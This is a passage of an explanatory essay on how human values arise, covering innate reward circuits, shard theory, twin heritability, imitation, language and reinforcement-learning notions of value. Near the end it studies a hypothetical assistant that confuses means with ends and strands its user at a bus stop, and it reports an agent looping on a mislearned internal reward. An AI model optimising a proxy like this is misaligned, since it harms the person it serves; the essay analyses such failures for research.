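Byrnes's most specific argument concerns the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits) of information, or less than a sixth of a bit per granule cell. This is far too little to list each cell's connections, so Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is random and that later circuits must learn what to do with the mixture. Consistent with this, genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in comparable cells. However, the genome could still encode a short rule that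 all the cells follow, and the wiring in one layer could be innate even if the wiring in another is random.

Byrnes is persuaded mainly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations, which is hard for anyone else to check. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker probably don't, because they think the mind contains many specialised innate systems.

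A commenter on Turner's essay cited a 1960s study suggesting that experience shapes even basic vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suggested that growing up among square corners produces the illusion. This is evidence that people learn how to see, but it has little bearing on how much their genes determine what they find rewarding.

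### How an innate alarm finds the concept of a spider

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't specify where in the brain the concept of a spider will form. He argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that genes don't have to, because a learning rule can find the concept.

Suppose a girl sees a spider run across the basement floor. An innate detector, probably in the superior colliculus, a visual part of the brainstem, responds to the skittering movement. The detector is crude, so a centipede would also set it off and a motionless spider might not. It makes her jittery, turns her eyes towards the spider and forces her attention onto it. Meanwhile, her cortex represents what she sees, including the spider and the basement.

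A small group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives these signals from the cortex and learns to predict the jitteriness. Byrnes calls such a group a short-term predictor. The innate reaction serves as the correct answer, and any error in the prediction changes the group's connections from whichever concepts were active.

A simple version uses the Rescorla-Wagner formula with a learning rate of 0.5 and the weights of the active concepts as the cue strengths. The innate alarm is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise.

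| Event | Innate alarm | Prediction | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "basement" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty basement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Empty basement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Spider in the bath | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The basement at first seems as alarming as the spider, but becomes less so with further experience. If her brother now tells her there's a spider behind her, the detector has nothing to respond to. But her concept of a spider becomes active, the predictor's output rises to 0.875, and this output can itself set off the jitteriness. Genes had to specify the detector, the reaction and the pathway that carries the reaction to the predictor, but not which neurons would represent spiders.

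If the girl had been daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, the predictor might have learned to make her jittery about the singer. Forcing her attention onto the spider prevents this. The scheme also needs a way to stop this learning from fading. If the detector's lack of response counted as 0 each time her brother warned her about a spider she couldn't see, three warnings would cut the weight from 0.875 to about 0.11. Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what is in front of her, and that the innate circuits accept its output at other times.

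*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why an ordinary critic would not be enough to keep a person wary of a spider she can't see. The critic might make her avoid the spider for a while, because the situation resembles one that led to punishment. But no punishment would follow, so she would eventually learn that unseen spiders are harmless and that closing her eyes solves the problem. The paper proposes that the thought of the spider produces real punishment, so she stays wary.

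This is the mechanism behind Byrnes's broad use of "primary reward", and it lets a crude detector produce quite a sophisticated reward. The scheme needs more work to explain how people lose a fear of spiders by handling them, since a real spider should keep setting off the detector. Perhaps the detector's response weakens with repetition.

Others gave Turner similar answers. One commenter gave the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby. This is normally its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognise her. A chick that meets a person first may follow the person, a mistake we would expect from a crude detector. Turner replied that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so it doesn't involve an inaccessible concept. He asked what simple signal could stand in for the thought that someone is cheating you, and found the candidates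 he could think of implausible.

Another commenter suggested that genes could pick out the concept of death by examples, as whatever follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Pope answered that children often have to be told that death is bad and that it isn't just a long sleep. Adults have good reason to dislike death because it would end everything else they value. He wrote that he would also hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, though no gene prepared him for that. His explanation of why people dislike death seems at least as good as one that relies on a special circuit.

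Much of this disagreement is about what counts as genes having access to a concept. Turner is right that a newborn has no circuit that detects thoughts about spiders. According to Byrnes, an adult does have one, and her genes made it very likely that she would develop it in a world with spiders. So the fact that a learned concept has no fixed location in the brain doesn't show that innate reward can favour only simple things. Turner later agreed that his essay should have discussed the control systems that regulated animals' bodies before the cortex evolved, though he still wanted evidence that these systems give genes access to abstract concepts.

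### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks people have dozens of innate drives. In *Two subsystems*, he compares the rules in the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that determines which forms to attach in California. The rules are numerous and specific, and they vary by species. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's rewards things that matter to a social animal. So although the detector behind each rule may be crude, together the rules specify a great deal.

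His most detailed proposal concerns how people react to one another's feelings. Suppose a woman sees her friend wince. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking turn on a signal that she is thinking of a person. For a fraction of a second, her attention leaves the sensations of her own body. A predictor that learned from her own pleasure and displeasure now responds to the idea of her friend in pain. Because the person signal is on, innate circuits treat the prediction as information about how the friend feels. They then produce a reward or punishment in the woman herself, roughly according to

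reward = importance × attitude × the other person's apparent feeling

Suppose a woman sees her friend wince. If the friend's apparent feeling is −0.8, the importance of the encounter is 0.5 and the woman's attitude toward the friend is +1, multiplying the three gives her a reward of −0.4, which is a punishment. If she saw the other person as an enemy, with an attitude of −1, the same wince would give her a reward of +0.4.

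Byrnes calls the first kind of response sympathy reward. It makes the happiness of friends and admired people pleasant and their suffering unpleasant, even when a person only hears about it. The person can escape the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away or no longer seeing the sufferer as a person or a friend. Byrnes explains compassion fatigue and some cases of dehumanisation as ways of escaping it without helping.

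Approval reward comes from the same circuit when the other person is thinking about her. If someone she admires looks her in the eye, her person signal comes on while his attention is on her, so she tends to be rewarded when he is pleased with her and punished when he isn't. She learns to want his admiration, and she can get a weaker version of the reward by imagining it. Byrnes thinks this is a large part of pride and guesses that some people do it ten thousand times a day.

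He explains norm-following the same way. A thirteen-year-old boy who admires seventeen-year-olds copies their clothes and ignores what forty-year-olds wear. Genes only have to specify the pleasure of approval from people he admires, not a taste for baggy jeans. Approval can influence him even when nobody is watching, because the situation resembles others in which someone found out.

A campaigner against employers who withhold wages might carry on even if the workers' gratitude stopped moving her, because she was proud to be someone who stands up for them. Byrnes holds that wants fade when they no longer lead to innate reward, so on his view both compassion and pride depend on that reward throughout life. Under shard theory, early rewards can build a concern for others that later operates without them. If a drug or injury removed sympathy and approval reward from an adult but left her knowledge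 and memories intact, Byrnes's account predicts that her concern for others would gradually fade, while under shard theory it could last.

### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps of his argument. He thinks the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems are very well supported. He is fairly confident in his explanation of how attention lets a person respond to someone else's feelings. His proposed circuit for compassion is speculative, and he expects it to be oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to signal the presence of a person or to distinguish friends from enemies.

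Rats provide some indirect evidence for the full circuit. In one experiment they chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and in another they released trapped rats, but only when the rats were on friendly terms. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this. For instance, rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without representing how that rat feels. Rats with the full circuit would also be expected to go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, but Byrnes found no clear evidence that they do.

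Byrnes has an explanation for why some people have much more sympathy than desire for approval, or the reverse, even if a single circuit produces both. If a woman reacts strongly to eye contact and hardly at all to a stranger's voice across the room, the circuit will mostly fire when others are thinking about her, so she will mostly learn to want approval. This may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any correlation between the two drives, so measuring that correlation would hardly test it. A more useful prediction is that people whose bodies react weakly to others should have less of both drives but normal hunger. Byrnes offers this as an explanation of sociopathy.

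The account of norms has a gap too. A reader pointed out that punishing rule-breakers can earn someone approval only if people already see it as a sign that she supports the rule, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza for dinner and the other holds out for sushi. Once people have noticed that anger shows what someone dislikes, they can use it to show their friends which side they are on. The reader found that plausible, but it means people must learn a social convention before the drive can produce this behaviour.

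Other researchers explain the same behaviour differently. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes pride as an evolved system that motivates people to do things others will value them for, and to advertise those things. According to Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, many theorists think people have a dedicated system for acquiring, following and enforcing norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. This account requires people to find approval rewarding but doesn't require Byrnes's circuit. Because these accounts all predict that people care what others think of them, everyday examples can't show which is right.

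The broader division of the brain has attracted more support. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis. Its author had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. The social drives are less settled. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to his earlier account of them, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

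### Miller's evidence from twins

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He called it a relatively blank-slate theory and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it, because genes partly explain why people's values differ.

Much of his evidence comes from twins. Identical twins have nearly all their DNA in common, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If genes affect a trait, identical twins should resemble each other more. In the simplest method,

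heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose a measure of political conservatism correlates at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins. Its heritability is then 0.4, meaning genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in that population. Another 10 per cent comes from the environment that twins share, such as their parents' income. The remaining half comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

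Miller cites a review that puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent, and a meta-analysis of 134 studies that gives a similar figure for the main personality traits. He treats personality as evidence about values because, for example, extraverts find company more rewarding. He also cites studies that found genetic influence on religiosity, food preferences, sensitivity to injustice and what people look for in a partner. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications on twins and found a similar average heritability, 49 per cent, across 17,804 human traits. For many traits, growing up in the same home made little difference.

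That last result is awkward for any theory in which childhood rewards build values. If parents' praise strongly shaped their children's values, two children raised in the same home should have more similar values than their genes predict. Shard theorists can reply that siblings get different rewards from different friends, teachers and accidents. They can also point out that most twin studies compare families within one culture, so they show little about the effects of a very different upbringing. Both replies are fair, but they still leave parents with less influence over adult values than the story of a rewarded child might suggest.

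Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, heritability should decline as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. One study found that the heritability of kind and helpful behaviour also increased between ages two and seven.

But learning from innate reward can produce this pattern. Suppose company gives one girl an innate reward of 1 and another girl 0.6, and neither has yet learned to value it. With a learning rate of 0.5, their learned values are 0.5 and 0.3 after one occasion, 0.75 and 0.45 after two, and 0.875 and 0.525 after three. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.35 and approaches 0.4. As long as differences due to chance don't grow as quickly, genes will explain more of the variation as the children get older. Byrnes adds that people try out various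 ways of living and keep those that suit them, so the more sociable girl will also seek out more company.

In a related reply about traits that appear late, Turner saw no reason why innate reward circuits could not differ between the sexes or become active at different ages. Pope had already suggested that such changes explain most of sexual desire. Miller is right, however, that the original essay on shard theory barely covered such differences. One commenter who liked the theory thought it would stay incomplete until someone described the settings that genes adjust.

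### Why heritability can't say where a value is stored

Miller's essay also challenged the argument about addresses. Genes don't need to scan an adult brain to shape it, he wrote, any more than they need to scan a spine to build one. Genetic variants spread if they build a slightly better spine. He described the extra eyes of jumping spiders, which let them see predators coming from behind, as a kind of fear of death built into the body.

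This shows that evolution can make animals good at avoiding death, which Turner never denied. He asked how a developing brain comes to fear the idea of death. A commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills. Evolution may favour people who acquire a useful desire even if no gene specifies what they desire.

Turner's best counterexample is mathematical ability. It is heritable, but our ancestors had no use for algebra, so a special circuit for it is very unlikely to have evolved. Genetic differences might instead affect how quickly certain brain areas learn or how their neurons first connect. Political values could be heritable in the same way.

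Miller also cited brain-imaging studies in which genes influenced connections throughout the cortex and the fatty insulation around its nerve fibres, and he argued that this contradicts learning from scratch. But the hypothesis already assumes that genes lay out the connections between areas and set how each area learns. The scans don't show whether a newborn's cortex contains a preference. One reply to his essay suggested that describing the innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. These numbers are guesses, but a theory that includes thousands of lines of innate reward code doesn't treat the brain as a blank slate.

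Heritability is the proportion of variation in a population that genetic influences account for, and people often misunderstand it, according to the Association for Psychological Science article *Myth*. Genes are the reason people have two eyes, yet they explain little of the variation in how many eyes adults have, since most people with one eye lost the other to injury or disease. A drive that everyone has to the same degree would likewise show no heritability, even if it were innate. Byrnes, who discusses these limits in *Heritability*, thinks differences between people in the same culture are often a sign of innate drives, while differences between cultures usually come from learning. People everywhere seem to want approval, some more than others, but what earns it varies between cultures.

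Genes can also affect values through other people. If adults encourage tall children to take charge, those children may come to enjoy leading, and twin studies will find that the love of leadership is heritable even if no gene acted on the brain's reward circuits to produce it. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* makes a similar objection to polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences to predict social outcomes. These scores can reflect people's circumstances, and researchers usually don't know the biology behind them.

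A heritability of 40 per cent could come from differences in innate reward, in learning rates, in the cortex's initial wiring or in how other people respond to a child. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested looking for a genetic variant that changes how people think about power and has no other visible effect. Finding one would show that genes can influence a particular value quite precisely, though the variant might act through either a specific innate drive or a preference in the cortex.

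To find out where a value is stored, researchers would have to alter one part of an adult's brain and see whether the value changed. They have come close with salt, since rats without a neocortex can still revalue it when they are low on sodium. Nobody has a comparable result for compassion or honesty.

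## Values acquired by imitation, language and reflection

Some people give a tenth of their income to strangers in countries they have never visited. Shard theory's account of the drowning child explains why most people do little for distant strangers, but it doesn't explain these donors. No innate circuit can detect a child the donor has only read about, and the donor may never hear whether the money helped.

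Near the end of their essay, Pope and Turner write that people also "learn values through processes like cultural osmosis or imitation of other humans", and that people can rework their moral outlook "without necessarily encountering any externally-activated reinforcement events". They leave both subjects for later essays.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader asked how shard theory explains romantic jealousy. One speculative reply was that a person who has heard many stories about jealous lovers learns to predict how such stories continue. When her partner laughs at someone else's joke, this prediction prompts a jealous thought, which credit assignment can then strengthen. On this view, reward still determines which of the thoughts supplied by culture last.

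### Taking over other people's ends

Rigoli argues that people can acquire ends without any such reward. Besides conditioned reinforcement, Rigoli proposes imitative incentive learning, in which a person works out what someone else is trying to get and comes to want it too.

It is hard to show that people acquire values by imitation. In 1963, Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were more likely to attack the doll than children who saw no film, and those who saw the attacker punished were less likely to. But the children may have learned only what attacking a doll leads to, which is knowledge about means rather than a new value. In an earlier experiment, nobody rewarded or punished the attacker, and the children still copied the attack later. Rigoli suggests that they inferred that the attacker wanted to damage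 the doll and adopted this aim, but they might instead have discovered a game that looked fun.

Later studies have similar problems. In 2004 Henk Aarts and colleagues had people read about someone trying to earn money. The readers then pursued money harder, but only if they already cared about it, so the story seems to have activated an existing desire rather than created a new one. In a 2015 study by Garvert and colleagues, people chose between small sums soon and larger sums later, first for themselves and then for a partner, who told them what he would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards his. Rigoli points out that the partner's feedback may have acted as reward and punishment. In a 2020 study by Najar and colleagues without such feedback, watching someone else choose between two symbols still influenced people. But the symbols paid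 money, so the watchers may have concluded that the chosen one paid better.

Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then saw other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing. When the researchers used the discs as prizes in another task, the children's performance improved.

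Rigoli concludes that the children now valued the discs for their own sake, because the discs had never come with anything else the children wanted. This conclusion is a little hasty, because a child who sees an adult handing out discs may think they can be exchanged for something later, as tokens often can, or may not want to be left out. A better test would let children earn discs in private after learning that the discs could never be exchanged for anything. Researchers also don't know how long such a want lasts if the child stops seeing others pursue it.

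*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) extends the idea to how societies pass on values. People are more likely to copy those who resemble them, have high status or are good at what they do, and Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that people also learn what to value from them. For example, a serf in medieval France might come to value obedience because his lord punishes him, because he hears tales of others being punished, or because he sees his neighbours obey. If the lord lost his power, the punishments would stop, but the serf's children could still copy their father's obedience. Rigoli and Lennon therefore expect imitation to slow changes in values that new rewards and punishments would otherwise bring about quickly.

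Imitation could explain the values of a donor who grew up admiring a generous aunt, but not those of the first person in a community to care about distant strangers, because that person had nobody to copy.

### An internal substitute for approval

A child whose parents praise her for sharing may still share when they are out of the room, although a simple reinforcement learner would stop without the praise. To explain this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest in *Value Internalization* that she learns to predict her parents' approval and then uses the prediction as a reward.

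They tested the idea on an artificial agent in a five-by-five grid. Each episode lasted up to 20 steps and began with the agent, a green goal square and three obstacles in random positions. The agent lost 0.045 in reward for every step forward. For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square, and then the caregiver left.

If the agent is four steps from the goal, the trip reduces its reward by 0.18. While the caregiver is present, the agent still gains 0.22 overall, but after the caregiver leaves, the trip brings only a loss. An ordinary agent, which kept learning after the caregiver left, had learned an effective policy for reaching the green square but soon stopped going there because the reward was gone.

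The other agent also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. At every step, this agent received

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the prediction replaces the real reward as soon as she leaves. Unlike a critic, the network predicts only the immediate reward. This agent kept reaching the goal as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

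The prediction also helped with harder problems. After training with one obstacle, the agent faced grids with five and had to learn from its internal reward alone. It did significantly better than a copy that could no longer learn, and about as well as an agent that still had a caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square, which required the agent to first move a boulder. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes.

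When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward but reached the goal less often, because it had found a loop of movements that the network wrongly scored as praiseworthy. A child who receives patchy or confusing feedback might similarly grow up with a conscience that is satisfied by the wrong things. The kind of feedback also matters, because the agent could not infer that the caregiver cared about the other player. If she had praised it for moving the boulder, it would have learned to treat moving boulders as the goal.

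These results show that a learned reward is sufficient to produce the effect, but not that children have one. The persistence is also partly built in, since the network learns only from rewards the caregiver gave while she was present. If it treated her absence as disapproval, its predictions would fade like any other expectation. A child would therefore need to distinguish their mother's absence from her disapproval. Byrnes solves a similar problem, that of the unseen spider, by having a predictor learn only at certain times.

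The model is awkward for both sides of the main dispute. The agent's goals come from its upbringing, as shard theorists would expect, but it pursues them only because something continues to reward it. The source of that reward is learned, whereas in Byrnes's account of pride an innate circuit rewards imagined approval.

### Values as concepts learned from language

Beren Millidge, who helped develop the Reward Bases model of salt appetite, gives language a much larger role. He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts. People learn what "generous" and "cruel" mean largely the way they learn other words, by predicting what those around them will say and do. Innate drives influence these concepts only loosely.

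Millidge observes that primary reward gives a well-fed person in a rich country little guidance for most of the day. Hunger and cold produce strong signals, but once she has food and shelter she still has to decide how to spend her time. He proposes that she then asks herself what someone like her should do. Her world model, which has absorbed much of her culture, predicts an answer, and she acts on it. He also suggests that the cortex can send reward-like signals to the dopamine system, so that a concept such as generosity can help train her later habits.

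In Millidge's account, the structure of the world model matters because evaluations spread between related concepts. Someone who supports one policy and keeps hearing about it together with another will come to represent the two as similar. Her approval of the first then extends to the second, even if they have no logical connection. This would explain why people's opinions on unrelated political issues so often go together, why repetition works as propaganda, and how a conversation can change someone's values without rewarding her.

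Millidge warns that his account goes well beyond the evidence and is almost certainly wrong in many details. Its main difficulty is that people can understand a value without adopting it. An anthropologist may learn to predict exactly what a strict religious community admires without coming to admire it. In the discussion of shard theory, one participant noted that high-functioning sociopaths live in the same society as everyone else but don't develop the same concern for others. He took this as a sign that innate reward matters a great deal.

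Millidge can answer that people give more weight to speakers they feel close to, and that praise and blame attach reward to some concepts and not others. That is reasonable, but it means that a person learns the concept of generosity through prediction and comes to care about it through something closer to reward.

### Goals that override the cues of the moment

ErisApprentice mainly criticizes shard theory for neglecting top-down control. For example, the sight of a juice carton may make a man reach for it, but he stops when he remembers that it belongs to a colleague. ErisApprentice connects this with research on two brain networks, one that picks out whatever is striking or has led to reward and another that directs attention according to the person's current goals.

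In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colours later caught their attention automatically, and the effect was greater in people who released more dopamine. Shard theory describes this kind of learned, context-triggered influence. ErisApprentice accepts that such influences are common and that they often override conscious plans, which is why people find it hard to stick to a diet. But in this view, the plans themselves come mostly from what people have heard or seen others do, rather than from their own history of reward.

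Control can also change how people evaluate what they get. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which people learned about options that paid different amounts. Some occasionally reported how they felt about an option, and others reported how much they expected it to pay. Those who reported expected amounts were less inclined to judge an option by comparing it with the alternatives they had first seen beside it. That inclination is one explanation for why Palminteri's participants preferred an option that loses money to one that wins it.

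Goals may even determine what counts as a reward. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* cites evidence that people can treat a new outcome as a success because it meets their current goal. They learn from it although it has never accompanied an established reward, and this learning involves reward circuits deep in the brain. This challenges any theory in which value can spread only from one rewarded thing to the next. But it doesn't show that people value the new outcome for its own sake. They may want to feel competent or to please the experimenter, as Rigoli says of people who follow instructions in a laboratory.

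Shard theorists have a good reply to part of this. The prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning and self-control, receives dopamine and learns from reward like other regions. A girl who stops to think before grabbing a biscuit avoids a scolding, and one who finishes her homework first enjoys the evening more. Credit assignment can strengthen the habit of stopping to think just as it strengthens the habit of grabbing. The shopper in Pope and Turner's essay who avoids the sweets aisle already exercises this sort of control.

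This explains why people deliberate, but not what they conclude. A boy may have learned long division because his teacher praised him, but the praise doesn't make 91 divided by 7 equal 13. If moral reasoning is at all similar, a person who has learned to follow arguments can reach a conclusion that nobody ever rewarded her for and that she may not welcome.

### A reader who gives up meat

Suppose a woman who has always enjoyed meat reads an essay by a vegetarian. He argues that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, that factory farms cause pigs great suffering, and that buying pork pays for it. She reads the essay alone, doesn't know any vegetarians, and has never visited a farm. She stops buying meat that week.

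A critic that stores one cached value for each food can't explain this, because she has had no disappointing meals. According to shard theory, her world model changed first. She now predicts that buying pork will lead to suffering, and her existing concerns, perhaps from growing up with a dog, count against it. She may instead have adopted the writer's goal as her own, if Rigoli is right about imitation. On the internalization model, the essay leads her to see eating pork as hurting an animal, and her learned sense of what her parents would approve of responds to that description. But her parents probably also praised her for eating her Sunday roast, so the model needs to explain why the new description prevails over the old one.

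In Millidge's account, the essay moves the concept of pork closer to the concept of cruelty. In a simple version, the reader's brain values pork as a mixture of related concepts. If dinner is worth 1 and cruelty −2, a mixture of nine parts dinner to one part cruelty is worth 0.7, while an equal mixture is worth −0.5. Pork becomes repellent even though the values of dinner and cruelty have not changed. Finally, if the change comes from top-down control, she has set herself a rule and uses it to overrule an appetite that is as strong as ever.

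Two discoveries in the following weeks could help to separate these explanations:

| What changed | She learns that the writer secretly eats meat | She is offered pork grown from cells, without harm to any pig |
|---|---|---|
| Her prediction of what buying pork does (shard theory) | She carries on | She accepts it |
| An end taken from the writer | She wavers | It depends on whether she thought he wanted to spare animals or to avoid meat |
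| Her internal sense of approval | She carries on | It depends on how finely that sense distinguishes the two kinds of pork |
| The association between pork and cruelty | She mostly carries on | She still finds it repellent |
| An explicit rule | She carries on | It depends on whether the rule is about harm or about meat |

The timing matters because after several years she would probably have new habits, vegetarian friends and a distaste for meat, whatever had started the change. An experiment could also give some readers the essay and others a text that mentions pork and cruelty together just as often but makes no argument. If both groups cut down on meat equally, that would favour Millidge's account. If only the first group did, the reasoning must have contributed something beyond association.

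Shard theory would be harder to distinguish from the explicit-rule explanation. Both allow her to give in when she smells bacon and to plan ahead by keeping it out of the house. The best test would be a reader who had never cared about animals, because shard theory implies that the argument would have no existing value in him to appeal to. But if he gave up meat anyway, defenders of shard theory could say that he had a shard for being consistent or for thinking well of himself. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure such concerns before he read the essay and say in advance which of them could persuade him.

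Many readers find the argument against eating meat convincing but keep eating it. A commenter suggested that philosophers would call Pope and Turner's "values" desires, because a person can believe something is good without being moved to act. One of the two replied that a belief that never affects what someone does isn't a value in the sense they meant. By that standard, these readers have changed their minds about meat but not their values. Some of them would disagree and say that they do value the animals but fail to live up to that.

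## Which learned or innate quantity counts as what a person cares about

A complete record of a woman's brain would show what her innate circuits respond to, what her critic has learned to expect, which reinforced circuits lead her to buy meat, and which goals she sets herself when she thinks about it. To say whether she values the animals she keeps eating, someone would still have to decide which of these to call her values.

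The decision is not arbitrary, because people already use the word for certain purposes. A good candidate should meet four conditions:

1. It separates ends from means. A woman can take the bus to see a friend without caring about buses.
2. It helps to explain what she does.
3. She can be mistaken about it. People say that they thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it dull. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay on how people learn what they value, treats such remarks as evidence that people have beliefs about their values and revise them.
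4. She can endorse or reject it on reflection.

Primary reward doesn't easily explain why people act. When the woman decides to visit her friend, she hasn't yet received any reward from the visit. *Reward Function Design* makes the same point about artificial actor-critic agents, in which the learned value function, not the true reward, usually determines whether a plan looks good. Byrnes can answer that innate circuits also respond to the thought of the visit, but then what she has learned to expect still explains much of her decision.

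Reinforced circuits explain action well, but equating them with values makes the definition of a value too broad. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Shard theory defines a value as a contextual influence on decisions, which implies that Radioman values radios being on, though most people would call his behavior a compulsion.

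Explicit goals are easy to reflect on, but people state goals that never motivate them, and they can be wrong about what they want. Reflection is also a less reliable test of what people value than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a man who wants to shout at a drunken reveller under his window and wishes he could resist the urge. He may wish this only because he fears that the reveller will throw rocks at the window. If so, his wish is weak evidence about whether the urge belongs among his values.

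Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that lists like this one leave out the way a person divides up their options. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asked whether to have spicy food might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options.

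Evidence suggests that people's backgrounds affect such divisions. When French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to mark a change of direction, as their language does. But Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether a person's abandoned values still affect her categories. Masha's question may help explain her lunch without being something she cares about, since she would presumably call the question a leftover habit.

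### The bus stop and the friend

The critic's value function can't separate ends from means, because it passes value back from ends to whatever leads to them. Suppose a woman waits for a bus in the rain on her way to see a friend. The wait is worth −1 to her and the visit 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic values the bus stop at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A cup of coffee at home is worth 2 and leads to nothing else. If the critic's values measured what she cares about, she would care about the bus stop four times as much as the coffee. If her friend moved in next door, the value of the bus stop would fall to −1, but she would not have lost anything she cared about.

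Aronowitz describes the obvious fix, which is to identify ends with the rewards the critic predicts. Ordering an ice cream has a high value but little reward, since the reward comes from eating it. In the example, the relevant rewards would be −1 for the wait and 10 for the visit.

Unfortunately, a person's choices may not reveal those numbers. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change an agent's rewards without changing its preferences between policies. In a simple version without discounting, each place gets a bonus, which the agent gains on arriving and loses on leaving. Suppose a second woman's rewards are the same as the first woman's except for a bonus of 5 at the bus stop:

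| Step | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the bus stop | −1 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Bus stop to the friend | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Total for the visit | 9 | 9 |
| Bus stop back home | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Total for giving up and going home | −1 | −1 |

As long as every outing ends at one of the two homes, the two women rank all their plans identically. Yet the first seems to dislike the bus stop and the second seems to enjoy it. An observer could tell them apart only by evidence other than their choices, such as how they react while they wait.

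### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that confusing reward with value even slightly can lead to the worst possible outcome. In their paper, "reward" means how much an outcome is worth to a person for its own sake, not a signal in her brain.

The central example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0 and an attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability, ε. From there it can move to an instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1, and then to a terminal goal, which gives a large reward, M. It then returns to the common state.

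In the example of the trip to the friend, let the common state be home and let each step last a day. Each day at home, the woman has a 1 in 100 chance of getting away. She then spends a day at a remote bus stop, worth −1, and a day with her friend, worth 20. The cycle takes 102 days on average and brings her a total of 19, or about 0.19 a day. Staying at the bus stop forever would bring her −1 a day, the lowest average possible under any plan.

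Now suppose an assistant plans her life using a score that mixes the true reward, r, with the value function, V:

score = (1 − β)r + βV

The degree of confusion, β, is 0 if the assistant has understood her perfectly and 1 if it treats value as reward. The value of being at the bus stop is about 18.6 higher than that of being at home, because the visit comes next, and the value of being with the friend is about 19.8 higher. With β at 0.07, the bus stop scores 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.6, or about 0.37, and the visit scores about 20. The assistant leaves her at the bus stop because staying there earns about 0.37 a day, while visiting the friend earns an average of about 0.20 a day over the whole cycle.

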